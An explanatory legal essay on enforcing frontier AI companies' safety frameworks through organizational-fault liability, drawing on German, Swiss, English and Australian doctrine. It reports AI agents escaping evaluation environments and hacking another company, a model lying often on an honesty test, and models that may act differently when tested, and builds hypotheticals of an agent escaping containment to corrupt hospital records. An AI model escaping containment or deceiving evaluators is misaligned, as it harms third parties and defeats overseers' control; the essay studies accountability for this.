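# Organizational fault and the enforceability of frontier AI safety frameworks

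## Frontier safety frameworks and the legal question they raise

A frontier AI company develops AI models at or near the limit of what the technology can do. A safety framework is a document in which such a company says how it will assess and reduce severe risks from its models, such as the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. No law required most of these frameworks when companies first adopted them. They cover technical matters like testing and computer security. They also cover how the company is organized, including who decides whether to release a model, who checks the test results, and where an employee can report a breach.

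Several legal systems already hold organizations liable for organizational fault, meaning fault in how an organization structures, staffs, supervises or runs its work, whether or not any individual was at fault. A court looking for such fault needs something to compare the organization with. A company's safety framework is an obvious candidate because its promises set out how the company means to organize itself. Whether courts and regulators could use the frameworks this way is unsettled. It is also unclear what companies would keep writing in their frameworks if courts and regulators did so.

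### What the frameworks contain

The companies that signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence, so the threshold rises as models improve. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan counts only a handful of frontier firms, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, several of which work closely with cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft.

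*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organization that tests frontier models, compares the frameworks of twelve companies. Most of the frameworks centre on a promise that, if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability, the company will have certain protections in place before going further. The description of the ability is called a capability threshold, and nine of the twelve frameworks have one. OpenAI, for instance, set a threshold at the point where a model gives novices (people with only basic technical training) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Evaluations test whether a model has reached the threshold. Seven companies commit to drawing out a model's full abilities in these tests, which matters because a model that refuses a dangerous request during testing may still be able to fulfil it.

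All twelve frameworks include deployment safeguards, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests or monitoring for misuse. Eleven also include security measures to protect the model's weights, the numerical parameters that a thief could use to run the model. Nine companies also set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), the earliest of the frameworks, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous biological materials, and put Anthropic's own models of the time at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if access to it substantially increased the risk of deliberate catastrophe, or if it succeeded at half of a list of tasks that are early steps toward copying itself and surviving unaided. Anthropic promised to test after every fourfold increase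 in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for better training methods. It designed the tests to trigger with a sixfold margin before the danger point, so a model that came just short of triggering them in one round should still be below that point at the next. If a test did trigger and the protections for level 3 were not ready, the company would pause training.

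A framework's governance provisions cover who decides, who checks, who receives information and how employees report breaches. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised a Responsible Scaling Officer who would report every quarter to the board of directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees with a say in choosing the board, "explicitly noting any deficiencies in implementation". METR found accountability provisions of some kind in all twelve frameworks, but they vary widely. G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, names the four executives on its governance board, which is responsible for investigating non-compliance. xAI mentions designating "risk owners" and lists steps that it "may" take in an emergency.

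*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria from established risk management standards. It found that most of the companies had not appointed a risk officer for AI safety, formed a board committee to oversee it or given their internal auditors an express mandate to check it. The assessment relied on published documents, so a company that publishes little may be better run than it appears.

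For organizational fault, the governance provisions are the most important part of the frameworks. An outsider with access to the company's files could check whether the officer existed and whether the quarterly report reached the board without taking a view on the science of AI.

### Who writes the frameworks and who can change them

The frameworks grew out of a period when governments asked AI companies for promises instead of legislating. On July 21, 2023, the White House announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to eight commitments on safety, security and public trust. The White House's text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), refers to a "duty to make sure their products are safe". This was not a legal duty, and the law firm Jones Day described the commitments as non-binding in *Leading Technology Companies Agree to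 White House's AI Safeguards* (2023).

Anthropic published its policy two months later, on September 19, drawing on an idea that METR, then named ARC Evals, was developing. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company described the policy as a set of technical and organizational protocols that it was "unilaterally adopting". In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would each publish a safety framework. They committed to set thresholds at which risks would be intolerable and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They also made an organizational commitment, to assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources". Four more companies joined later, and by December 2025 twelve had published a framework.

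Since then, legislators in California, New York and Illinois have made frameworks compulsory for the largest developers, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS. A company may now have both a compliance framework, which it writes to satisfy such a law, and a voluntary one. Anthropic has both. Its *Transparency Hub* presents the Frontier Compliance Framework of December 2025 as the document for California's law and keeps the Responsible Scaling Policy as "our voluntary safety policy".

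A company that writes a voluntary framework also interprets it. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article in the newsletter Model Republic, gives an example. In one version of its framework, xAI ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on that test, arguing that the threshold did not apply to a coding model. That reading may have been defensible, but nobody outside xAI had the authority to reject it.

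Companies can revise their frameworks too. Anthropic required its board to approve changes after consulting the Trust, but both bodies are Anthropic's own. The Seoul signatories reserved the right to change their approaches and promised to publish their reasons, yet *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* documents cases in which companies appear to have weakened commitments without explanation. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) attributes part of the erosion to competition, since a company that lowers its standards gives its rivals a competitive reason to do the same. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes external assessments of compliance as limited, in part because no standardised audits exist.

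### Negligence, crime and regulation

On Ramakrishnan's reading, ordinary negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can sue. To win a negligence case, that person must establish a duty of care, a breach of it, causation and damage. A breach is a failure to meet the standard of care, the level of precaution that the law requires. *AI liability: no regulation, no caselaw, no problem for English law*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, gives much the same list for English law and adds that the loss must have been sufficiently foreseeable.

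*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives a hypothetical case that illustrates these terms. Researchers assess a new model by prompting it to write a computer worm. The worm exploits a gap in the company's containment measures, spreads to millions of machines and damages property. Duty would be easy to establish, because a company owes reasonable care to everyone whom its activities foreseeably put at risk. Damage would also be easy to establish, though less so if the victims had suffered only financial loss or distress, for which negligence law gives redress in narrow circumstances. To prove causation, the victims would have to trace their loss to the company's failure. The main dispute would be over breach, which depends on how good the containment should have been.

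The word "reasonable" does not by itself settle whether a defendant met the standard of care, so courts look for a concrete rule or practice to use as a benchmark. A safety statute, an industry custom, or expert opinion may supply one. If the company's own framework had described how it would contain a model under test, the victims' lawyers would want to use it as the benchmark.

Suppose further that no researcher was careless. Each did the assigned task competently and assumed that someone else had checked the containment. Vicarious liability makes an employer liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, so it would not help the victims if no employee committed a wrong. They would have to argue that the company breached its own duty to organize, which is a duty to allocate tasks, supervise and control so that others do not come to harm.

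In July 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) recounts that Anthropic then reviewed its own evaluation runs and disclosed three intrusions it had missed, from environments left unsealed "due to a misunderstanding". A misunderstanding can result from one person's carelessness, but the fault is organizational if it arose because nobody was assigned to check.

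The liability discussed so far is civil, meaning that the injured party brings the claim and the usual remedy is money. In criminal law, the state prosecutes, must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and generally must show a guilty mind. Slabe, who proposes a new offence for AI companies, argues that a conviction publicly condemns the conduct as wrong, which an award of damages does not. He also argues that no existing offence squarely fits the attack on Hugging Face, because the American and English rules for convicting companies both require a human wrongdoer. In regulatory liability, an agency or a state attorney general enforces duties that a statute places on the company, usually through fines. No one needs to have been injured, and the company's state of mind may be irrelevant for a breach such as a missed reporting deadline.

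### The argument in five premises

The case for enforcing safety frameworks through organizational fault depends on five premises.

1. Law can hold an organization liable for defective structures. Slabe points to British offences of failing to prevent fraud or bribery and to Australian experiments with locating fault in a company's culture. The doubt is how far such rules extend beyond the fields for which legislators and judges made them.

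2. A company's own rules can serve as the benchmark. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts treat departure from an industry's safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. A rule that one company wrote for itself is weaker material, since it may ask for more than reasonable care. Even so, the law firm Hogan Lovells warns its readers that plaintiffs can recast a statement of good intentions as "a self-imposed duty". *Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (2026) takes a middle line on standards in general: in negligence they are evidence of what was reasonable and do not replace that inquiry.

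3. The frameworks are definite enough to serve. A quarterly report to the board either exists or does not. Thresholds are another matter, because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes, the frameworks typically lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds of the sort that aviation and nuclear power use.

4. Someone can sue or prosecute, prove the case and obtain a remedy. Hugging Face did not sue; it formed a partnership with OpenAI to repair the damage. Other victims may never learn that they have a claim. A person whose bank login a criminal steals with the help of AI may have no idea that a model was involved, let alone whose.

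5. Enforcement does not empty the frameworks of content. Ramakrishnan expects the threat of tort liability to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their models. The same reasoning applies to promises. A company that expects to meet its own sentences in court has a motive to write fewer of them.

The premises affect one another. A definite promise makes a good benchmark, so a cautious lawyer will want to keep it out of the document. Establishing the second and third premises therefore makes the fifth harder to sustain. Legislation can change this, because where a statute requires a company to follow its own framework, a regulator does not need to persuade a court that a private rule expresses reasonable care.

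### What "enforceable" could mean

Much of the disagreement over whether the frameworks are enforceable comes from people using "enforceable" to mean different things. A company might, for example, promise to employ a safety officer and then leave the post empty for a year.

If enforcement means damages, the vacancy alone gives nobody a claim, because a victim has to show an injury that an officer in the post would probably have prevented. Damages are also poorly suited to the frameworks' purpose. Anthropic's 2023 policy addressed catastrophes on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and a company cannot pay more than it has. As van der Merwe and colleagues point out, tort law gives a company no financial incentive to avoid the part of a loss that exceeds its resources.

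Penalties avoid both difficulties, because a regulator with the right statute could fine the company for the vacancy before any harm occurred. Some enforcement may be possible even without a statute on AI. In *Those AI commitments from the tech companies aren't just voluntary*, the law firm Kelley Drye argued that the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, could enforce the White House pledges despite their "wiggle room".

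An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. Here the court would order the company to fill the post. Criminal courts can reach a similar result after a conviction. Slabe mentions orders to withdraw a model, and probation that requires a company to build and maintain a compliance programme under supervision. Such orders are the most direct way to enforce governance provisions, because they require the company to do what it promised.

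Finally, the prospect of any of these may be enough to change what the company does. It might fill the post because its lawyers don't want to explain the vacancy to a jury, or it might pay more to settle a claim because the post was empty. Van der Merwe and colleagues observe that the vast majority of viable tort claims settle before judgment, and that the threat of long litigation can shape what companies do. A framework could therefore affect a company's conduct for years without any court ruling on what it means. Settlements are often confidential, so this form of enforcement is the hardest to observe.

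## What organizational fault is

A company can leave its safety officer's post empty for a year without any employee being careless. For example, the officer gave proper notice, the finance department froze hiring across the company, and no manager was assigned to find a stand-in. If a reasonable company would have kept the post filled, the fault is organizational.

To find organizational fault, a court has to establish what the organization's arrangements were, including who had which tasks, what information reached whom and what checks existed. It then compares them with those the standard of care required. An employee's mistake can be evidence of poor arrangements but doesn't prove them, since well-run organizations also have careless employees. An organization can also be badly run without any of its employees being careless.

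### The unassigned check

A hypothetical case helps to distinguish organizational fault from related doctrines. An AI company tests its new agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, in an environment with no internet connection. The infrastructure team receives a request to let the environment download software updates and, following its instructions, opens a connection. The evaluation team starts a test the next morning. Its instructions do not include checking that the environment is still closed, because it was always closed when the team wrote them. The security team monitors the systems that customers use, and its instructions do not cover test environments. Nobody has the job of checking the environment after a change. The agent finds the connection, enters a hospital's network and corrupts patient records.

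The hospital cannot sue the agent because an AI system is property under current law and has no legal duties of its own (Mukherjee and Chang, *Operational Agency*, 2026). Whether the hospital can recover from the company depends on the doctrine.

Vicarious liability requires a wrong by an employee, and here there was none. Each team followed its instructions, which were sensible but incomplete. Bant and Faugno (2024), in *Corporate Culture and Systems Intentionality*, identify this as a known weakness of the doctrine, because a company can escape liability for serious, long-running misconduct if no individual was responsible for it. The hospital's lawyers would still look for an employee at fault. If a manager had the job of dividing up the checks and forgot this one, the manager was careless and the company would be vicariously liable. The case is hard only if each team wrote its own instructions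 over the years and nobody had the job of reading them together.

Under the identification doctrine, which matters most in criminal law, a company is guilty only if its "directing mind and will" is guilty. The phrase comes from a 1915 judgment by Viscount Haldane and covers the directors and certain senior executives, whose states of mind count as the company's (O'Sullivan, *An Analysis and Critique of the Failure to Prevent Model*). A prosecutor who charged the company with recklessly damaging computer data would have to show that one of these people knew of the risk and took it anyway, but none of them had heard of the connection. In *Meridian* (1995), Lord Hoffmann allowed courts to look further down the hierarchy where the purpose of a particular rule requires it. That would not help the prosecutor, because nobody at any level had a guilty state of mind.

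The identification doctrine also favors companies whose directors know little about misconduct. Bant and Faugno remark that the boards of corporate wrongdoers often readily admit they were oblivious to rampant misconduct. A company that sends its board a quarterly report on safety deficiencies, as Anthropic promised to do in 2023, gives its directors knowledge that could be used to convict the company, while a rival with no reporting line is less exposed to conviction. If the legal test were organizational fault instead, the missing reporting line would count against the rival.

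The collective knowledge doctrine allows a court to combine what several employees knew. The infrastructure team knew the connection was open and the evaluation team knew an agent would run that morning, so together they knew enough to see the danger. American lawyers associate the doctrine with *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). According to *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, an article in the University of Chicago's law review, courts use it relatively sparingly, and most scholars read the case as setting no limit on what can be combined. The article objects that this could cover essentially innocent conduct, because a company's employees "are not a hive mind". O'Sullivan quotes a similar doubt from the Australian judge James Edelman, who in 2016 found it hard to see how a company could act unconscionably when none of the people through whom it acted did so.

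Adding up what individuals know also fails when none of them knows about the problem. If the connection had opened as an unnoticed side effect of some other change, the company's arrangements would be just as bad, but there would be no knowledge to add up. Something close to this happened at Crown, an Australian casino operator. O'Sullivan recounts that cashiers there combined several deposits into one database entry, so the staff responsible for detecting money laundering could not tell how many deposits a customer had made. Patricia Bergin, who led a public inquiry, rejected the allegation that Crown had turned a blind eye. She found that the staff were looking and that "it was just that they could not see".

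Product liability makes a commercial seller liable for harm from a defective product, and the court examines the product rather than the organization behind it. The company in the invented case had not sold the agent, and the agent may not have been defective. Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts treat an AI system's safety architecture as a proxy for a standard of care. A court might learn a good deal about the agent from that architecture, but little about why nobody checked the connection.

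Strict liability requires no fault. If a legislature imposed it for escaped agents, the hospital would only have to prove that the agent caused the damage, and the company would be liable even if it had employed three people to check the connection. People sometimes confuse strict liability with vicarious liability. *Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (Bucy, 1993) explains that strict liability punishes A for something that happened despite A's best efforts, while vicarious liability punishes A for what B did.

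The hospital's remaining argument is organizational fault. It would argue that a reasonable company testing agents would have assigned someone to confirm, after every change, that the environment was still closed, and that this check would have revealed the open connection before the test began. If the court accepted both points, the company would be liable even though no employee was careless. Whether a court would consider this argument depends on the country, and in criminal law a statute is usually needed.

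### Changing the facts

In the first variation, the company has assigned the check, and its software blocks every test until a named engineer confirms that the environment is closed. One evaluator, in a hurry, uses that engineer's password and starts the test. The structure is sound, so there is no organizational fault unless the company should have foreseen this misuse of the password. The company is still vicariously liable in negligence, because the evaluator was careless while doing the company's work.

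American criminal courts have taken this logic far. Bucy describes a case in which a purchasing agent at a Hilton hotel in Portland, Oregon, threatened to stop buying from a supplier unless it contributed to an association for attracting conventions. The hotel's manager and assistant manager testified that they had told the agent not to threaten suppliers, and the company's president testified that such threats were against company policy. The court still convicted Hilton of antitrust violations. In another case, two relatively minor officials at Basic Construction rigged bids for road paving contracts, and the court held the company liable despite its long-standing and strictly enforced policy against bid rigging. Bucy criticises such rules for ignoring the company's own culpability. American judges do consider it at sentencing. Under guidelines that took effect in 1991, a convicted company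 could cut its base fine by as much as 95% through good conduct such as an effective compliance programme, while a company whose senior staff had condoned the crime could face four times the base fine.

Suppose instead that nobody has the job of checking, as in the original case, but the agent escapes through an unknown flaw in the software that isolates the environment. The infrastructure team never opened a connection, and no check would have found the flaw. The company's structure is as bad as before, but the hospital loses its negligence claim because that structure did not cause the damage. It would win under strict liability. A regulator might also be able to fine the company for not assigning the check, if a statute required it to. For real victims, the cause may be unclear, and the logs that would show it belong to the company.

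The last variation is the most relevant to safety frameworks. The company has an excellent written procedure, under which an engineer inspects the environment after every change and signs a form. For months, however, the engineers have signed without inspecting anything, and their managers know it. The forms would still look perfect. The hospital can rely on vicarious liability because the engineers were careless. It can also allege organizational fault because the company tolerated the habit. Bant and Faugno argue that a court should judge a company by the systems it actually operates, and that a large gap between formal policy and daily practice can itself amount to misleading conduct. A safety framework is therefore only part of the evidence about how a company is organized.

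### Why an organization can be at fault

The argument so far depends on the assumption that an organization can be at fault in its own right. Philosophers and criminal lawyers have offered several explanations of how that is possible, which lead to different results in the hospital's case.

The moral philosopher Peter French located a company's intentions in its Corporate Internal Decision structure, which Bant and Faugno quote him describing as the way the company "makes decisions and converts them into actions". The structure has two parts, an organization chart and a set of rules for recognizing when a decision counts as the company's. A decision that passes through it belongs to the company, and the company's reasons for it need not be those of any one member. French and the philosopher Patricia Werhane concluded that sometimes nobody can divide a company's responsibility among the individuals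 involved, even in principle. Garrett (1989) calls this the thesis of unredistributable corporate moral responsibility. He saw why people might want it to be true, since critics of a company could blame it while its defenders insisted that the managers were innocent.

French's theory explains why the decision to open the connection was the company's own. It helps less with the missing check, because nobody decided to omit it.

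Pamela Bucy's *Corporate Ethos* (1991) offers a test that relies less on formal decisions. As Bant and Faugno summarize it, a company has an ethos distinct from the values of the people who work there, and it should be criminally liable only if that ethos encouraged the wrong. Hilton would have had a good defence under this test. For the AI company, a court would ask what it rewarded. If the company gave bonuses for fast testing and criticized teams that stopped to check, its ethos encouraged the escape. If it normally took containment seriously and overlooked one step, it would probably not be guilty, even though its organization was faulty. Bucy's test is therefore narrower than organizational fault in general, which makes sense for a theory of crime.

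Brent Fisse and John Braithwaite looked at what a company does after the harm. Braithwaite (2022) defines reactive fault as a failure to respond responsibly to crime detected within the organization. *The Allocation of Responsibility for Corporate Crime* (Fisse and Braithwaite 1988), in a passage that Bant and Faugno quote, measures the response by what the company proposes by way of "internal discipline, structural reform, or compensation". An AI company would show little reactive fault if it compensated the hospital and assigned the check the same week, and a lot if it closed the incident report and carried on. This test is practical because prosecutors can examine a company's response more easily than they can reconstruct how its procedures developed. Anthropic reacted in the way the theory encourages when it searched its past evaluation runs after the attack on Hugging Face and disclosed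 three intrusions. But reactive fault does little for the first victim, whose records were already corrupt before the company responded.

Elise Bant's theory, systems intentionality, draws on all of these. Bant's *Catching the Corporate Conscience* says in its abstract that a company's state of mind is "manifested in its systems, policies and practices". Bant and Faugno argue that people can act with or without a recipe, but a company has no mind or memory of its own, so it can act purposefully only through procedures. A system of conduct is a coordinated set of steps toward some end, a practice is a habit, and a policy is a more general statement of purposes and values. Once a claimant has shown that a system existed, the starting assumption is that the company intended the conduct the system produced and knew in outline how the system worked. The company then has to produce evidence of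 a mistake or accident. The steps a company left out are also part of its system, so if a system is bound to cause serious harm over time and has no mechanism for catching it, the omission may show that the company was reckless or even that it intended the harm.

Raymond Finkelstein, who led a later royal commission on Crown, took this approach to the deposit records. O'Sullivan reports that Finkelstein found "a compelling challenge" to the idea that Crown had facilitated money laundering inadvertently. O'Sullivan adds that outsiders had repeatedly warned Crown about the procedure.

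The theory has since reached the High Court of Australia, in *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024), where a private college lost its appeal against a finding of unconscionable conduct. Neilson (2024), in *High Court decision a ‘game changer’ for corporate fraudsters*, reports that the college had removed consumer safeguards from its enrolment process to secure more government funding. According to O'Sullivan, two of the judges, Michelle Gordon and James Edelman, applied systems intentionality. Edelman had doubted in 2016 that a company could act unconscionably through blameless people. The case concerned consumer law and safeguards that the college had removed on purpose, so it is weaker authority for faulting a company that lacked a check nobody had thought of.

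The outcome for the AI company could depend on how broadly a court described the system, and lawyers on each side would argue for the description that suited them. If the system is "testing agents", the company ran it hundreds of times without a recheck, so the omission would look like part of the design. The open connection would look like an accident if the court described the system as "downloading updates". Bant and Faugno acknowledge that a court must choose the right level of generality.

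### Objections

One objection is that group fault is a fiction. According to course notes from Youngstown State University, the philosopher John Danley replied to French that only beings with certain physical and mental properties can intend anything or bear moral responsibility. Danley also argued that French's decision structures do not reflect how companies really make decisions. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) makes a legal version of the objection. It argues that Haldane, influenced by Hegel and other German idealists, came to picture the company as a human being, and that judges have been stuck looking for its mind ever since. The post recommends abandoning corporate *mens rea*, the guilty state of mind that most crimes require. Diamantis (2016), in *Corporate Criminal Minds*, by contrast, accepts that companies must in some sense have mental states to commit most crimes. He uses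 findings from cognitive science to challenge the assumption that jurors need fundamentally different procedures for attributing such states to companies and to people.

The objection matters much less in negligence. The standard of care concerns conduct, so a court can decide whether a reasonable company would have assigned the check without attributing a mental state to anyone. The company's legal personality may well be a fiction, but the law already relies on that fiction when it allows the company to own its servers and sue its suppliers. Danley's second point still applies, and it is a good reason to look at actual practice instead of the organization chart. The objection applies fully to crimes that require intention or knowledge, unless one accepts Bant's theory or something like it.

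Organizational fault could also let individuals escape responsibility. An executive who knew about the open connection could avoid blame if a court called it a systemic failure. Bant shares this concern. The abstract of *Corporate Evil* describes "a problem with the system" as a familiar excuse for even egregious and repeated wrongdoing. In 2015 the US Department of Justice responded to similar concerns with the Yates memorandum, which put individual accountability at the centre of its policy on corporate wrongdoing.

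The simplest reply is that corporate and individual liability can coexist, because a finding that the company was badly organized does not acquit the executive. Concentrating on individuals also has dangers. Laufer (2019) points to the perverse effects of pushing liability down the corporate hierarchy, and a company that dismisses one employee may change nothing else. Bant and Faugno cite the bribery proceedings against the engine maker Rolls-Royce, which ended in a 2017 agreement with British prosecutors. The main employee dealing with a corrupt executive at one customer resigned, and the judge noted that the remaining employees carried on as before. *Varieties of Responsibility and Organizational Crime* (Braithwaite and Fisse, 1985) draws on interviews with 30 head-office executives to examine how companies govern individual responsibility internally. A court that takes reactive fault seriously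 can use those internal systems by treating a failure to discipline the people responsible as part of the company's own fault. Still, the worry is justified where prosecutors have limited time and a company offers to pay a large fine quickly, because prosecutors may take the money and never establish what the executive knew.

The third objection, that organizational fault is just ordinary negligence under a new name, is largely correct in civil cases, since the hospital still has to prove every element of negligence. But organizational fault lets the hospital prove breach by pointing to a missing task instead of a careless person, which is a modest change in theory but decides the invented case.

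In criminal law the objection assumes that organizational fault can never be worse than carelessness. Sir Brian Leveson, the judge in the Rolls-Royce case, took a similar view when he called failing to prevent bribery "less egregious" than bribery, because the company's "operative minds" had not taken part. Bant and Faugno disagree. Leveson himself called the bribery "endemic", and they argue that long-standing practices from which the company profited showed what it intended. Their argument is persuasive for a practice that lasted for years in several countries. It would be hard to apply to an AI company that overlooked one check, which is negligence. But if an engineer had warned twice that nobody was rechecking the environment, and the company had kept the procedure because rechecks delayed its tests, the company would have been reckless, because it knew about the risk and accepted it.

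## The duty to organize in civil law

German courts have held businesses liable for bad organization since at least 1907, under the name *Organisationsverschulden* (organizational fault). They developed the doctrine because the German Civil Code makes it fairly easy for employers to escape liability for what their employees do. Courts in Switzerland, England and the United States imposed similar duties, mostly where vicarious liability also had a gap.

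### The employer's excuse in German law

Under section 823(1) of the Civil Code, anyone who intentionally or negligently injures another person's life, body, health, freedom, property or similar right must pay for the damage. If the harm was indirect or resulted from an omission, the claimant must also show that the defendant breached a duty of care. Bader explains in *Civil Liability for Human Rights Violations* (2022) that courts generally assume such a duty exists when someone creates or controls a hazard. A company that tests AI agents capable of breaking into other people's computers would probably owe this duty.

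Because a company acts only through people, Section 31 sets out whose conduct counts as the company's own. The section was written for associations but also applies to companies, and it covers the board, its members and other representatives appointed under the organization's constitution. If a director of an AI company negligently decided to skip containment checks, the company itself would be liable and would have no excuse.

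Section 831 covers everyone else who works for the company. The employer is liable for damage that an employee unlawfully causes while carrying out a task, unless the employer proves that it selected and supervised the employee carefully. Bader calls the rule much narrower than vicarious liability in English law and observes that employers can qualify for this excuse rather easily.

A large firm could use the excuse even more easily. The leading example is *BGHZ 4, 1* (1951), a judgment of the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court. A sixteen-year-old farm worker was transporting gasoline on an estate when his horse bolted and seriously injured the plaintiff. The estate's manager had hired the boy and assigned him the task. The court held that the owner of a large enterprise cannot be expected to select and supervise all its staff, so this owner had to prove only that he had chosen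 and supervised the manager with care. Critics had objected that a rich owner could then avoid paying, while the manager, who might be at fault, had too little money to compensate the victim. The court replied that large enterprises already existed when the Code was enacted, and that its drafters would have written a special rule if they had wanted one.

On its own, this rule would let a company protect itself by adding layers of management. The judgment limits that tactic by keeping the owner responsible for the general system of supervision. If there is "a defect in the organizational structure", the owner is liable under section 823(1) for their own negligence, even if they prove that the manager was well chosen.

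A claimant who relies on organizational fault therefore argues that the company's activity created a risk to others, that the company had to organize itself to control that risk, that its leadership failed to do so, and that the failure injured one of the rights listed in section 823(1). Matusche-Beckmann (2001), in *Das Organisationsverschulden*, sorts the duties by what the company must provide: enough staff, staff suited to their tasks, general instructions and supervision, and the necessary equipment. Leaving a safety officer's post empty for a year would be a failure to provide enough staff.

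German courts also require a company to put a representative whose acts count under section 31 in charge of each important area of its work. If the company leaves such an area to a junior employee, the courts treat that employee as such a representative, and the company loses its excuse. This is nearly the reverse of the identification doctrine in criminal law, under which a company benefits when its senior people know little. An AI company would therefore gain no legal advantage by leaving the containment of its most capable agents to a junior engineer.

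### The fowl pest judgment

In November 1963 a vet vaccinated a farmer's chickens against fowl pest. The disease broke out a few days later, and more than 4,000 chickens died. The vaccine contained active viruses. The manufacturer had used formaldehyde to inactivate them, but it then filled the bottles by hand, and bacteria probably got in during filling and reactivated the viruses. Nobody could establish whether a worker had been careless or the filling method was to blame.

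The farmer had no contract with the manufacturer, because the vet had bought the vaccine. The lower courts let her benefit from the vet's contract, but the Bundesgerichtshof rejected that approach in *BGHZ 51, 91* (1968). She had to rely on delict, the German counterpart of tort, where claimants normally have to prove fault.

Courts had for some time helped claimants in her position by accepting evidence of a chain of events that usually points to organizational fault. A manufacturer could rebut that inference by showing that the defect might have arisen in another way, often with evidence about its own factory that an outsider could hardly disprove. The 1968 judgment reversed the burden of proof on fault. The claimant must still prove that a defect in the product caused the injury and that the defect arose within the manufacturer's area of responsibility, but the manufacturer must then prove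 that it was not at fault.

The court justified the change on the ground that the manufacturer has better access to the facts. The manufacturer organizes production and controls the finished goods, while an outsider cannot tell whether management was negligent, a worker made a mistake or a machine broke down in a way nobody could have prevented. If the cause remains unknown, the manufacturer bears the consequences.

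The vaccine company could not meet the burden. Its own expert testified that its methods met "normal requirements", but he also called hand filling an older method that needed improvement. He recommended a better sterile workbench, dry sterilizers and regular tests of the filling room for germs. The court held that these improvements were neither technically nor financially excessive and might have prevented the contamination. A public institute had inspected and approved the batch, but that did not clear the company either. On this reasoning, an AI company could not clear itself simply by proving that its containment was as good as its competitors'.

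The court left open whether the rule applied to small businesses, and later extended it to a restaurant that had served contaminated food at a wedding. Lenz and Bertram report in *Product liability* that the court confirmed the established rules in August 2023, in a case won by the manufacturer of a hip prosthesis that had broken.

It is less clear that the rule would help the victim of an escaped agent. The fowl pest judgment covers people injured when someone uses an industrial product for its declared purpose, and an agent that escapes during an internal test has not yet been released as a product. The judgment's reasoning still fits well, since the company holds the logs and knows who was supposed to check what. But reversing the burden of proof for organizational fault in general would make a company liable whenever it could not explain an accident, which is close to strict liability.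 In *Risk and Strict Liability*, Brüggemeier (2012) classes liability for a business's "systemic fault" as "quasi-strict" when the burden of proof is reversed.

The judges in the fowl pest case held that only the legislature could create strict liability for products. Brüggemeier describes how German legislators have introduced strict liability for one technology after another, beginning with a Prussian statute on railways in 1838 and continuing with cars, aircraft, atomic energy and genetic engineering. Germany has no such statute for AI in general, so a claimant who cannot use product liability usually has to establish fault.

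In Germany, Matusche-Beckmann warns that the doctrine is so imprecise that courts can use it whenever a gap in liability seems unfair to them, which would undermine the principle that liability requires fault. *Organisationspflichten und Organisationsverschulden* (Steege 2022) examines other criticisms, including that courts judge a company's organization with hindsight. The hindsight criticism has force, because a missing check looks obvious once an AI agent has escaped through an unchecked connection. A safety framework written before the accident could reduce the problem, since it shows which precautions the company considered necessary before it knew what would go wrong.

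### Switzerland, England and American hospitals

Article 55 of the Swiss Code of Obligations gives employers an excuse much like the German one, but the Swiss Federal Supreme Court made proper organization a condition of that excuse. In the *Schachtrahmen* case of 1984, a lifting loop cast into a concrete shaft frame gave way while workers were moving the frame, and one of them was injured. The court held that, besides carefully selecting, instructing and supervising its employees, the manufacturer had to organize the work suitably and, where necessary, inspect its finished products. If a final inspection was impossible or unreasonable, the manufacturer had to choose a safer design. Because article 55 already puts the burden of proof on the employer, a Swiss claimant does not need a separate rule to shift it.

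The reasoning about inspection in the *Schachtrahmen* case could extend to AI. Developers cannot always test reliably for a dangerous ability, especially if a model behaves differently when it detects a test. Under that reasoning, a company in that position could not excuse itself by pointing to the limits of testing, and would have to build or contain the model in a way that depended less on the tests. No Swiss court has yet applied the case to AI in this way.

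In England the gap in vicarious liability was the doctrine of common employment, which prevented employees from suing their employer over a fellow employee's carelessness. The House of Lords avoided this doctrine in *Wilsons and Clyde Coal v English* (1938), an appeal from Scotland. A miner was leaving a colliery at the end of his shift when the haulage machinery started and crushed him. The company argued that it had left the technical running of the mine to a qualified manager, as legislation required. The Lords held that an employer owes each employee a personal duty to provide competent staff, adequate equipment and a safe system of work with effective supervision. The company could delegate the work of meeting this duty, but it remained liable if the manager did that work negligently.

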